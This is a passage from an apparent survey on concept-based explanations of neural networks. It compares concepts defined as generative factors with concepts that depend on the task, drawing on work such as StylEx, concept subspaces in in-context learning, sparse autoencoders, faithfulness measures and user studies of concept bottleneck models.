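Other models put predefined concepts inside the generator. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a bottleneck that researchers can insert into an image generator after training. The bottleneck represents a concept such as smiling with one score for "smiling" and another for "not smiling", and researchers can change these scores to steer the image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps.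 Changing a concept produces an altered version of the image, while separate connections carry structural details around the bottleneck. These connections help keep the rest of the image the same, but they also mean that the named concepts only partly determine the result.

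## How the concepts found in a trained network change with the question

CLAP, CoLiDR and the causal model of Sinha and colleagues were designed to contain concepts. Most trained networks have no built-in concept layer, so an analyst has to look for the concepts after training. The easiest way to see whether those concepts depend on the task is to keep the inputs the same and change only the question. Researchers have done this with photographs of faces and eyes, pictures of trees, and prompts for language models.

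### Two questions about the same faces

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), trains an image generator to explain one particular classifier, which itself stays fixed. An encoder turns an image x into a code w, and the generator receives w together with the classifier's output C(x). From these it computes a long list of style coordinates, which control the details of a new image x′. The generator is a StyleGAN, the same kind of network that GenCBM uses. Training minimises

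L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

L_adv and L_reg are standard terms for training a StyleGAN to produce realistic images, and L_rec penalises differences between x and x′. The last term brings in the classifier:

L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)).

This term penalises any change in the classifier's output when the generated image replaces the original. It therefore pushes the generator to reproduce details that determine the output, even when they take up very few pixels.

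StylEx then searches for the style coordinates that most affect the classifier's output. To explain the answer "dog", for example, it takes images that the classifier labels as cats, raises and lowers each coordinate in turn, and records how much the score for "dog" changes. It keeps the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images for which that coordinate has a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. This produces a short list of attributes, which an analyst can inspect by comparing images before and after each change.

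*Explaining in Style* applies StylEx to two classifiers of the same collection of faces, one for perceived gender and one for perceived age. Its online supplement lists the top eight attributes for each.

| | Perceived gender | Perceived age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stubble | Skin pigmentation |
| 2 | Moustache | Eyebrow thickness |
| 3 | Lipstick | Glasses |
| 4 | Eyebrow thickness | Dark or white hair |
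| 5 | Nose width | Lip thickness and position |
| 6 | Eye makeup | Bangs |
| 7 | Bangs | Eye makeup |
| 8 | Raised eyebrows | Dark or white facial hair |

Eyebrow thickness, eye makeup and bangs are on both lists, and the other five attributes differ. StylEx produces only the changed images, and people name the attributes. Each classifier also had its own generator, so "eye makeup" may not be exactly the same change for both classifiers.

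The lists alone don't show whether the attributes for each question came from a common set or arose from the question itself. A comparison with ordinary StyleGANs, trained without the classifier, helps to answer this. For each classifier, the researchers changed up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's answer flipped.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
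|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, the ordinary generator did almost as well, so it already contained attributes that both classifiers use, and the question only had to select among them. For retinas it failed completely, because it produced only healthy ones. The signs of disease became available as attributes only when the generator trained with the classifier. Kazhdan and colleagues found a similar weakness in VAEs, which learned some factors poorly when another factor changed the image much more. (Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping 94% of the answers took 40 attributes.)

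Because the generator receives the classifier's output, a single coordinate might come to mean "older" as a whole and change hair, skin and glasses together, which would restate the classifier's answer instead of explaining it. Two user studies suggest that this mostly did not happen. In one, people watched two animations of the same change, then picked which of two new animations also showed it. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for attributes that an earlier method had picked from an ordinary StyleGAN. In the other study, people described the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate but one, all the descriptions shared a word. Since people were asked only for the most prominent change, they may have left out smaller changes elsewhere in the face.

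*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) applies StylEx to eight medical questions. Three used photographs of the outside of the eye. For cataracts, the attributes StylEx found included spoke-like opacities in the lens, already known to doctors. For high blood sugar, they included pale eyelid margins, and for low haemoglobin, thicker and denser eyeliner. The eyeliner result is probably because women wear makeup more often than men and tend to have less haemoglobin. A classifier that predicted race from chest x-rays responded to the apparent position of the collarbones. This position also depends on whether the patient was standing or lying in a hospital bed, and the racial mix of those two groups differed in the data.

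Eyeliner is a generative factor of the photograph that almost anyone can name. Like the vertical bar in Chalupka and colleagues' example, it belongs in an explanation of the network even though it has no effect on haemoglobin. Lang and Cole-Lewis stress that StylEx cannot establish causes in the world, and they had a panel of clinicians and social scientists interpret each attribute.

### Separating what changes the answer from what changes the picture

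An earlier method looks for both kinds of factor at once. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide the code of a VAE into two parts, α and β. Changing a factor in α should change the classifier's output Y, while changing a factor in β should alter only the image. Training maximises

I(α; Y) + λ · D,

where I(α; Y) is the information that α carries about the output, D measures how closely the generated images match the real ones, and λ sets the balance between the two. Shared information normally shows only that two things go together. Here it also measures causal influence, because the model draws α independently of β and nothing else affects α, so observing a value of α has the same consequences as setting it.

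The method needs no labels for the factors. To choose the number of factors, the researchers first add factors to β until the images stop improving. They then convert β factors into α factors one at a time until I(α; Y) stops rising.

For a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, this procedure gave one factor in α and seven in β. Changing the α factor altered the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, which changed the classifier's answer. Changing the β factors altered features such as slant and thickness but not the answer. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, the researchers replaced one factor at a time with a random value and regenerated the image. The classifier's accuracy fell sharply when they replaced an α factor but hardly changed when they replaced a β factor.

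O'Shaughnessy and colleagues contrast their aim with the search for "data generating factors". They require only that the relevant coordinates (α) be separate from the irrelevant ones (β), not that each coordinate match one meaningful property. The division therefore depends on the classifier. In their introductory example, the classifier detects colour, so colour belongs in α and shape in β. For a classifier that detects shape in the same pictures, shape would belong in α and colour in β.

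A factor that turns a 3 into an 8 comes close to restating the label. The researchers' analysis of a simple "and" classifier shows how this can happen. Its probability of yes is

σ(a₁ · x) · σ(a₂ · x),

which is high only when two conditions hold together, as for a heart on the left. When λ is small, both factors in α point in the direction that makes both conditions more true at once, which is the merged concept. As λ grows, the need to generate realistic data pushes the two factors towards right angles. The choice between merged and separate concepts thus depends partly on a training setting that has nothing to do with the classifier.

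Even a large λ does not make one factor correspond to "heart" and the other to "left". In this example, the data and the generator are Gaussian and linear, so rotating the two factors together changes neither term of the objective. The same ambiguity makes it impossible to tell size and brightness from their blends using images alone.

### Trees judged by their leaves or their branches

StylEx and the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a separate classifier for each question. A single network can also answer two questions about the same input if a cue indicates which one applies. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) studied this in people and networks in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*.

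In one experiment, 32 people decided whether to plant trees and received rewards or penalties for their choices. The trees' leaves and branches varied independently in density. The colour of a frame showed which of two contexts applied. The right choice depended on the leaves in one context and on the branches in the other. Nobody told the participants this rule, but their accuracy rose from 64% to 88% with training.

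The networks had a simpler version of the task. They saw blobs instead of trees, and had to judge their horizontal position in one context and their vertical position in the other. Each network had one hidden layer, and an extra input indicated the context. The researchers varied how large the connection strengths were before training, and this decided what the hidden layer kept:

- With large initial weights, called the lazy regime, the weights into the hidden layer changed little. The layer kept both positions in both contexts, arranged in a grid.
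- With small initial weights, called the rich regime, the layer kept the relevant position in each context and strongly compressed the other. The two relevant positions lay along directions at right angles.

Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, while rich ones performed better on noisy inputs. In the rich networks, six dimensions were enough to describe 95% of the variation in activity, and three of those were enough for full accuracy. In the lazy networks, describing the same share of the variation took nine dimensions, and full accuracy took eight of them.

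The compression in the rich networks depends on the context input. For many hidden units, the two contexts have weights of opposite sign, so one context raises the unit's input and the other lowers it. The units output zero when their total input is negative, so each context switches off a different group of them. The units that stay active have connections mainly from the relevant position, so the other position barely affects the answer. Up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one context. Disabling these units lowered accuracy to about 70%, while disabling the units that responded in both contexts did not reduce it.

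The lazy and rich networks both learned the task from the same images and questions. An analyst would find something close to the generative factors inside a lazy network, but concepts that change with the question inside a rich one. The factors in the lazy network only weakly support defining concepts as generative factors, because they are there mainly because the network changes its input so little. Penalising large weights during training pushed networks with large initial weights towards the rich solution, so the result depends on ordinary training choices as well as on the initial weights.

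The concepts found can also depend on the layer. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes networks with two hidden layers that took the tree images themselves as input. When the two tasks alternated in training, the first hidden layer represented leaves and branches along perpendicular directions. The second represented the feature relevant to each task along parallel directions, so that a leafy tree in one context resembled a branchy tree in the other, and the representation reflected the tree's appearance less and the answer more.

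Brain scans from the tree experiment showed a similar difference between regions. Flesch and colleagues could read out the density of both leaves and branches from early visual cortex, whichever feature mattered. In three regions of parietal and frontal cortex, they could reliably read out only the relevant one. People in whom these regions separated the tasks more clearly also made choices that followed the two rules more closely, although the correlations were moderate (0.27 to 0.38). Recordings from monkeys that judged either colour or motion gave the expected pattern in one animal, while a single feature dominated in the other. (Flesch and colleagues later corrected the figures for the monkeys, in which they had swapped the labels for colour and motion.)

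### Asking an image encoder a question

The cue in the tree experiment selected one of only two questions. Newer image encoders accept the question as text, so researchers can vary it freely for the same image. A standard encoder such as CLIP instead gives each image one fixed vector, so the similarity between any two images is also fixed.

*FocalLens* (Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) trains encoders on triples of an image, an instruction and a correct response. For a picture of a dog, the instruction might be about the dog's breed or what it is wearing. Training moves the vector for the image and instruction towards the vector for the correct response and away from the vectors for other responses. One version is built on CLIP and another on a language model that accepts images.

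The test used generated images of coloured shapes, with four colours, four shapes, and random sizes and positions. Each encoder ranked the other images by similarity to a given one. The table shows the mean average precision, which is 100 when every matching image ranks above every non-matching one.

| Encoder | Same colour | Same shape | Same colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 90.2 | 99.4 |
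| FocalLens, built on CLIP | 87.3 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| FocalLens, built on a language model | 99.9 | 82.6 | 98.9 |

CLIP's vectors must contain information about colour, because they gave almost perfect results when both properties had to match. But the distances between the vectors depended mostly on shape. In this test, the question changed how much weight each generative factor received and did not create a new concept. Conditioning did not always help, since the version built on a language model did worse than CLIP on shape.

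In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) instead fed text into the layers of an existing encoder, DINOv2. Their model, SteerViT, leaves DINOv2's original weights unchanged and adds small modules that combine the text with the image at every other layer. They trained it to mark the part of an image that a phrase refers to. To test it, they edited objects such as a fruit bowl into photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes, then searched for other pictures of the same kind of scene with the same object. DINOv2's top result was correct in 43.7% of cases, and SteerViT's in 96.0% when the text named the object. When the text named a random wrong object, SteerViT's score dropped by 48.3 percentage points, almost to DINOv2's level, so the improvement depended on what the text asked for.

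Natural photographs are much harder. In GeneCIS, as *MagicLens* (2024) describes it, a model receives an image and a keyword and must pick the best match from about 14 candidates. The keyword may name something to focus on or something to change, so "car" can mean a similar scene with cars added. Ruthardt and colleagues report that SteerViT ranked the right image first in 25.4% of cases, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2 and 18.7% for a method designed for the benchmark. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

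A fixed list of factors can serve different questions about coloured shapes, because a question about colour needs only the colour coordinate, but real images may not have a short list of coordinates to choose from. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026), people compared images in sets of three and picked the odd one out with respect to an aspect such as pose, lighting or background. The aspects were free text, and the 24,342 sets averaged between ten and eleven aspects each. A factor list for these images would have to include every aspect that anyone might ask about. Even the strongest vision-language models often disagreed with the majority of people about which image was the odd one out.

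Encoders of this kind can also store the answer itself. FocalLens learns to match the wording of a correct response. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) prompts a model to describe a chosen aspect of an image, such as the object or the artist, in one word. In one error, the model gave the name of Childe Hassam for a painting by George Luks. A vector close to the word "red" helps find red things, but it does not explain why the encoder treats an object as red. FocalLens vectors do hold somewhat more than a colour word. When the shapes had arbitrary colours instead of four named ones, the similarity between vectors had a rank correlation of 0.41 to 0.56 with the similarity between colours, compared with 0.16 for CLIP.

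### Questions that a language model infers from examples

A language model can also infer the question from examples in its prompt. After "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", the right completion for "Italy" is its capital, but after "France: French" and "Japan: Japanese", it is a language. This ability, called in-context learning, requires no change to the model's weights.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, analyse it with a linear model. An input x is a list of d numbers, and a task is a list of weights w, which gives the answer y = w · x. All tasks in a family have the form

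w = Uβ.

The matrix U has r columns, where r is much smaller than d, and β is a list of r numbers that differs between tasks. The answer y = β · z depends on the input x only through z = Uᵀx. Tang and colleagues call the entries of z concept coordinates. The examples in a prompt then only have to determine the r numbers in β.

Ridge regression, a standard way to fit weights to examples, provably splits exactly into a regression on z and a leakage term from the other directions. If z is uncorrelated with the rest of the input, the error in β depends on r, not d, and the leakage shrinks as the number of examples grows.

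In this model, the matrix U is the same for a whole family of tasks, as the factor definition implies, and the weights β change with the question. Enough different tasks determine the subspace spanned by U, but the axes can still be rotated within it. Training a network on many tasks at once leaves the axes undetermined in the same way, so neither result identifies concepts that a person could name.

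#### Copying a subspace between prompts

To look for such a subspace in a real model, Tang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts that each contained 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as country to capital. They also made corrupted prompts in which the examples no longer followed a single relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. At layer 30, they found the directions in which the model's internal state varied most closely with the targets. They then copied parts of the state from an intact prompt into the run on the corrupted prompt with the same query.

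| Part of the state copied | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 65.5% |

Intact prompts gave an accuracy of 66.0%, so less than 2% of the dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption. In another test, the researchers copied in the state from a prompt with a different relation. When they copied only the concept subspace, the answer followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 2.5% with no copying. They found a similar pattern in a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and in a translation task.

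These experiments show that a small part of the state controls the answer, but that part may not represent the question. Layer 30 is close to the end of the model's 32 layers, and the copied state came from a run on the same query, so the 73 dimensions might contain the answer "Rome" instead of the relation "capital of". Copying had almost no effect in the first 15 layers and became much more effective after layer 21, which fits either reading. A better test would use a different query, for example by copying the subspace from a prompt about Italy into a run about Japan. If the model then answered "Tokyo", the subspace would hold the relation, and if it answered "Rome", the subspace would hold the answer.

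### Features sought without a question

Sparse autoencoders, which supply the pool of concepts for *AnyBottle*, look for features without any question in view. A common version rewrites the activations a of one layer as

f = ReLU(Wa + b), â = f₁d₁ + … + f_K d_K,

and training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_K).

Each dₖ is a direction in the layer, called a feature, and fₖ is how strongly the input activates it. The K features together form the dictionary. The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most activations at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning.

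The number of features, K, is chosen by the analyst and can determine what the features mean. Suppose a layer represents square, ellipse, heart, left and right by five directions of length 1, all at right angles, and adds the two that apply to an image. A dictionary with K = 5 can hold exactly these directions. Each image activates two features, each with strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. With K = 6, the dictionary can have one feature for each combination, such as "heart on the left". Each image activates one feature with strength √2, so the penalty drops to about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can rebuild the activations exactly, so training favours the merged features once K reaches 6.

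Both cases use the same images, network and question. The smaller dictionary contains the values of two generative factors. The larger one contains "heart on the left", which looks like a concept made for a task, but it also contains "ellipse on the right", whatever the task is. Sparse features can therefore coincide with factors or with task concepts, although they are optimized to give a short description of the layer and not to match either.

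The hidden layer that a sparse autoencoder is trained on still depends on the questions the network was trained to answer. In a rich network like those of Flesch and colleagues, the position that matters for only one task is almost absent from the hidden layer while the other task is active, so a sparse autoencoder would have little information for recovering it. In a lazy network, the autoencoder would have information about both positions. So the features it finds in a network trained on one narrow task may be relative to that task, even though the analyst never mentioned it.

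### Matching the answer without matching the network

Whatever the source of the concepts, someone has to check that they account for what the network computes. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, did this for seven methods that discover concepts without labels. They call an explanation faithful if a reader could get from it to the network's output. Their measure computes the score for class i as a simple weighted sum,

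ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁cᵢ₁ + … + αᵢ_K cᵢ_K,

where cᵢₖ is the value of concept k for that class and αᵢₖ is the importance that the explanation gives it. It then converts the scores into probabilities p̂ᵢ and compares them with the network's own probabilities pᵢ:

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|.

The result is the share of probability that the explanation puts on the wrong classes. Earlier measures often covered only the top class or the correct one. They could also use a complicated function to map the concepts to the output, and Kumar and Ahuja object that a reader could not follow such a function.

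They tested their measure on explanations of known quality for a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the Caltech-101 dataset. When they kept the right concepts but made the importances random, the explanation still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of images, although it misplaced 86% of the probability. An earlier measure, which trained an extra network with about a million parameters to interpret the concepts, still matched the top class 97.6% of the time when both the concepts and the importances were random. Both results show that an explanation can give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the network being explained.

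The same pattern appeared in methods that people use. Each method had five concepts per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class as the network | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 93% |
| C-SHAP | Directions chosen for completeness | 6.3% | 88% |
| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 90.6% | 88% |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 98.9% | 63% |
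| MCD | Subspaces instead of single directions | 99.4% | 43% |
| HU-MCD | Subspaces and image segmentation | 99.7% | 38% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse features | 99.2% | 20% |

Five of the seven methods matched the top class for more than 90% of images, but even the best of the five misplaced nearly a fifth of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja attribute part of the problem to the fact that most of these methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. Concepts found only from piano images may suit the question "Is this a piano?", but they give unreliable scores for other objects, so they cannot explain how the network divides probability between a piano and an accordion.

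The sparse autoencoder was the most faithful on this task, but it did less well elsewhere. On the face attributes in CelebA, it predicted 81.9% correctly, compared with 96.6% for MCD. For a network that estimates age from a face, the autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. As its dictionary grew, the autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only the two subspace methods improved steadily with more concepts before levelling off.

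Another common check is to delete a concept and measure how much the network's performance drops. Kumar and Ahuja consider such checks unreliable, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it and may produce internal states that never occur in practice. StylEx and the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reduce the second problem by changing an attribute in a generated image while keeping the image realistic-looking. But their conclusions depend on the generator, which may change several things at once.

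The new measure is also limited, because it applies only to the last layer, where the output actually is a weighted sum, and does not measure whether a concept is informative. The perfectly faithful explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's tests consists of the network's own final weights. For the class "piano", its only concept is the direction that the network uses to score pianos, so the explanation again just restates the answer.

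## Studies of how people form and use concepts

An explanation has to make sense to its reader, so it matters whether people divide the world into anything like generative factors. Psychologists studied this long before deep networks were common, and machine learning researchers have since observed people using the concepts that networks learn.

### Factors that people can separate

Images alone can't show whether their factors are size and brightness or two blends of them, but most adults would choose size and brightness. *The development of features in object concepts* (Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut, 1998) reviews experiments in which adults could attend to either size or brightness and ignore the other. Adults find it hard to attend to only the saturation or only the brightness of a colour, even though a program could set them independently. Children seem to have the same difficulty with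 size and brightness.

Practice at a task also changes how well people perceive a factor. Goldstone trained people to sort squares by size or by brightness, then asked them whether pairs of squares were identical. They judged more accurately than untrained people along the dimension they had sorted by, especially near the boundary between the categories. In other experiments, adults learned through training to separate saturation from brightness. Some generative factors therefore match how adults perceive things, but for others the match depends on age and experience.

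### Categories made for a goal

People make up ad hoc categories to reach a goal. Someone leaving a burning house might group the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket as things to save, although they have little else in common. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, contrasts these with common categories such as birds, which are based on properties that occur together. An animal with feathers, for example, probably also flies and builds nests. Common categories don't look like independent generative factors either, because they arise from correlations between properties.

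In one experiment, 24 students saw sets of four items and tried to name a category that covered all four. One set was moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half the students first read a short story about a character with a goal, which for this set was about a man the Mafia wanted to kill. Students rated how easy the task was from 1 to 7. For ad hoc categories like this one, ratings averaged 6.3 with a story and 4.3 without. Judges also sorted the labels that twelve students gave each set, and found about two different categories when the students had read a story and almost six when they hadn't. The stories did not make it easier to name the categories fruit, birds and sports.

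People grouped the same items differently when they had a goal, as we would expect if concepts are relative to a task. But the experiment compared grouping with a goal to grouping without one, and did not compare two different goals for the same items.

Ad hoc categories are also less established in memory. In another experiment, 36 students learned 48 words in 12 groups of four. Students whose groups were common categories recalled words from an average of 9.4 groups, while students given ad hoc categories and students given random groups both averaged 7.3. Yet in a separate test, people agreed as much about which items were good examples of ad hoc categories as they did for common ones. People can apparently build a concept for a purpose and use it consistently without already having it stored in memory. An explanation limited to the concepts a person already has would leave out others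 they could understand once they knew the purpose.

Barsalou explains goal-based categories by how people select and combine familiar properties. Among things not to eat on a diet, the best examples are those with the most calories, and other properties matter little. Someone worried about fire can combine two familiar properties, being flammable and being near a heat source. On this account, the goal determines which existing properties people use, much as the task determines which factors to combine in the causal model of Sinha and colleagues.

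### Features that a task creates

Schyns and colleagues argue that selecting and combining existing features is not always enough, and that learning a category can create new ones. If the mind's building blocks were large, such as cones and cylinders, they could not represent every difference between objects, while blocks as small as pixels could represent any difference but would not capture regularities such as symmetry.

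The strongest evidence they give is an experiment by Schyns and Rodet with drawings of "Martian cells". Every cell in category X contained one blob, every cell in Y contained another, and every cell in XY contained both, side by side. One group learned X, then Y, then XY, and another learned XY first. The researchers then showed them cells in which the two blobs were apart. People who had learned XY last put these cells in XY, which suggests that they saw XY as a combination of two features. People who had started with XY put the cells in X or Y, as if the adjacent pair were a single unit.

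The concepts "heart" and "left" differ from the merged concept "heart on the left" in the same way. Both groups learned the same three categories, so the set of tasks cannot explain why they saw the blobs differently. The order in which they learned the categories affected what they saw. Two people who ask the same question may therefore need explanations with different concepts.

In a related experiment, untrained people divided lumpy "Martian rocks" into parts in many different ways. After learning to sort the rocks into categories, people tended to outline the parts that the categories depended on.

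A commentary printed with the article argues that a fixed set of features with different weights could explain these results. It adds that both groups might come to see the cells the same way after enough practice with all the categories. Schyns and colleagues acknowledge that people behave the same way whether a feature doesn't exist or has a weight of zero, so the evidence for new features has to be indirect.

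In *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, Hummel and Kellman (1998) ask what makes a feature new. The visual system must compute every feature from the signals of early vision, so no feature is new in the strictest sense. Non-linear combinations of older features are new in a weaker sense, but ordinary neural networks routinely learn them. Abstract properties such as squareness are the difficult case, because no list of retinal signals defines them. As far as they knew, nobody had shown how people discover such properties.

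They also argue that perception limits what people can learn from a task. People learn relations between nearby parts more easily than between distant ones, and they notice a corner in an outline far more readily than a subtle change in its curve. People cannot learn some properties at all, even when the properties are defined exactly. A network might build such a concept for its task, and the concept would be relevant to the task but useless in an explanation.

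Perruchet and Vinter (1998) argue that new features form as a by-product of attention, even when no one tells people which category an object belongs to. If they are right, people's concepts depend on what they have looked at as well as on what they have had to decide.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people find disentangled codes easier to use. In each puzzle, participants saw a starting image, a target image and one slider for each coordinate of a model's code. Moving a slider immediately changed the starting image. Participants tried to make the two images at least 90% alike, and could skip a puzzle after trying for 30 seconds.

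The researchers used dSprites and a set of curves called Sinelines, each the sum of a straight line and a wave. The five factors of a curve are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 online workers tried a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders were the true factors. The table shows the share of puzzles they solved and each model's DCI disentanglement score.

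| Model | dSprites: DCI | dSprites: solved | Sinelines: DCI | Sinelines: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
| VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

People solved more puzzles with more disentangled models on both datasets, although only the difference between the autoencoder and the true factors was clearly significant. In a small think-aloud study, one person worked out all five true factors of dSprites on the first puzzle. With the VAE, two sliders moved the object diagonally, and the same person found the relationship confusing.

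A simpler test did not show this advantage. Other workers looked at sample images and judged whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, in the version with grouped examples, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Some true factors are hard to see in isolation. A rotation of almost a full turn looks like no rotation, and changing the frequency of a very shallow wave leaves the curve almost the same. People also told the researchers that they matched pictures without trying to understand the coordinates. The test therefore gave little evidence about how well people understood either model.

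Ross and colleagues then gave 105 workers handwritten digits, which have no known factors, and required a match of only 75%. When the models had five coordinates, people solved 38% of the puzzles using the autoencoder, 40% using the VAE and 62% using a VAE variant that pushes its coordinates towards independence. They did best, at 73%, with a version of that variant that had also learned from people's digit labels and had a separate control for the digit. All ten people in a think-aloud study found this last model easier to understand than the autoencoder, largely because they could choose the digit.

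These experiments are good evidence that people can control an image more easily through separate factors, but they don't test whether factors help people understand a classifier's answer. The design also favours factors, because rebuilding a whole image requires all of them, and a control for "heart on the left" would have been of little use for that task.

### One network, two explanations

Analysts often explain a trained classifier using concepts from a probe dataset, a set of images with concept labels that they run through the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used two such datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

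The simplest method predicted the network's answer from a weighted sum of the labelled concepts, and the main concepts changed with the dataset used. For a hockey arena, they included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. For a cornfield, they were field and plant with ADE20k, but tyre and dog with Pascal.

Two other methods were also sensitive to the dataset. One names individual units after the concepts that activate them, and 60 of 123 units got very different names with the two datasets, such as "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The other, TCAV, was used to compute vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

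The network, its task and its training images stayed the same, so it would have one set of concepts under either the factor definition or the task definition. The explanations probably differed because the probe datasets had different contents. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

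#### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet and a screen door, those concepts should be easier to learn than "bathroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used probe dataset and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five most important concepts in one explanation of it scored from 9.6% ("screen door") to 39.9% ("toilet").

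The likely reason is that a whole room offers many clues, while a countertop or a screen door may fill only a small part of the picture. Explanations are also limited to the concepts someone has labelled, whether or not they are easy to detect. The comparison is somewhat uneven for the scenes, because the network had trained on the scenes themselves, while the concepts were detected only by a linear classifier on another network's features. Still, a network is unlikely to base its answer on a concept that is much harder to detect than the answer itself.

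#### How many concepts people can use

The researchers also recruited 125 online workers, divided them into groups, and asked them to mark which concepts were present in each image. With 8 concepts to check, people found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image. With 16, they found 61.0% in 28 seconds, and with 32, they found 56.8% in 46 seconds. Asked how long an explanation they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64, although the longer explanations matched the network more often.

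Ramaswamy and colleagues put the upper limit at 32 concepts. This limit is based mostly on participants' preferences, since no group had to recognise more than 32 concepts, and recognition was already worse at 16 than at 8. Developers looking for faults might accept longer lists. Even so, the result counts against explanations that list every factor of a complex photograph, and against showing users all 112 attributes of the bird models. Selecting concepts for the task would shorten the list whether or not the concepts are generative factors.

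Participants also had to predict which of four classes the network would choose. For the concept groups, the researchers took the class favoured by the concepts that participants marked as their prediction, which was right 63% to 65% of the time. A group that saw example images instead was right 60% of the time and needed only 12 seconds per image. The interface added up the scores for the concept groups, so the comparison mainly measured how well they spotted the concepts and is weak evidence of whether people understood the network.

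### Correcting concepts and making decisions

Koh and colleagues tested corrections to a bottleneck model's concepts by substituting the true labels, without human users. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people made the corrections. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology judged ten pictures of skin conditions with help from a model that had 22 clinical concepts, and 104 other people played blackjack with help from a model that identified the cards. Some blackjack players saw no concepts, and some could see concepts but not change them.

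Furby and colleagues found that people with access to concepts agreed with the model more often but were not significantly more accurate. People sometimes trusted the model when they shouldn't have. Of those who could change a concept, 7 of the 12 doctors and 23 of the 52 blackjack players tried to do so. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes and 29 of the players' 243 altered the model's answer. People needed several attempts to understand how the model made decisions, and its process did not always match their own.

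A larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit under some conditions. It analysed data from 705 people who either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong. They did this without help, with the model's answer alone, with its answer and six concepts, or with concepts they could change.

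For emails, people were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% with concepts, whether or not they could change the concepts. Adding concepts to the answer did not help significantly overall, but it seems to have helped people notice the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they could not change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

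Across both tasks, concepts helped more than the answer alone only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively used the controls. The email concepts included "operational tone" and "time pressure", which are partly a matter of opinion, while the sparrow concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. A concept can predict the answer well and still be a poor basis for corrections if the user cannot tell whether it is present.

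### The comparison that is missing

No published user study appears to have directly compared generative factors with task-relative concepts. The existing studies can't be used to choose between them, because each study's design suits one kind of concept. Ross and colleagues gave people a task that required every generative factor. Bogani and colleagues chose three concepts that predicted each class, so the concepts were relevant to the task from the start, and everyone with the same task received the same six concepts.

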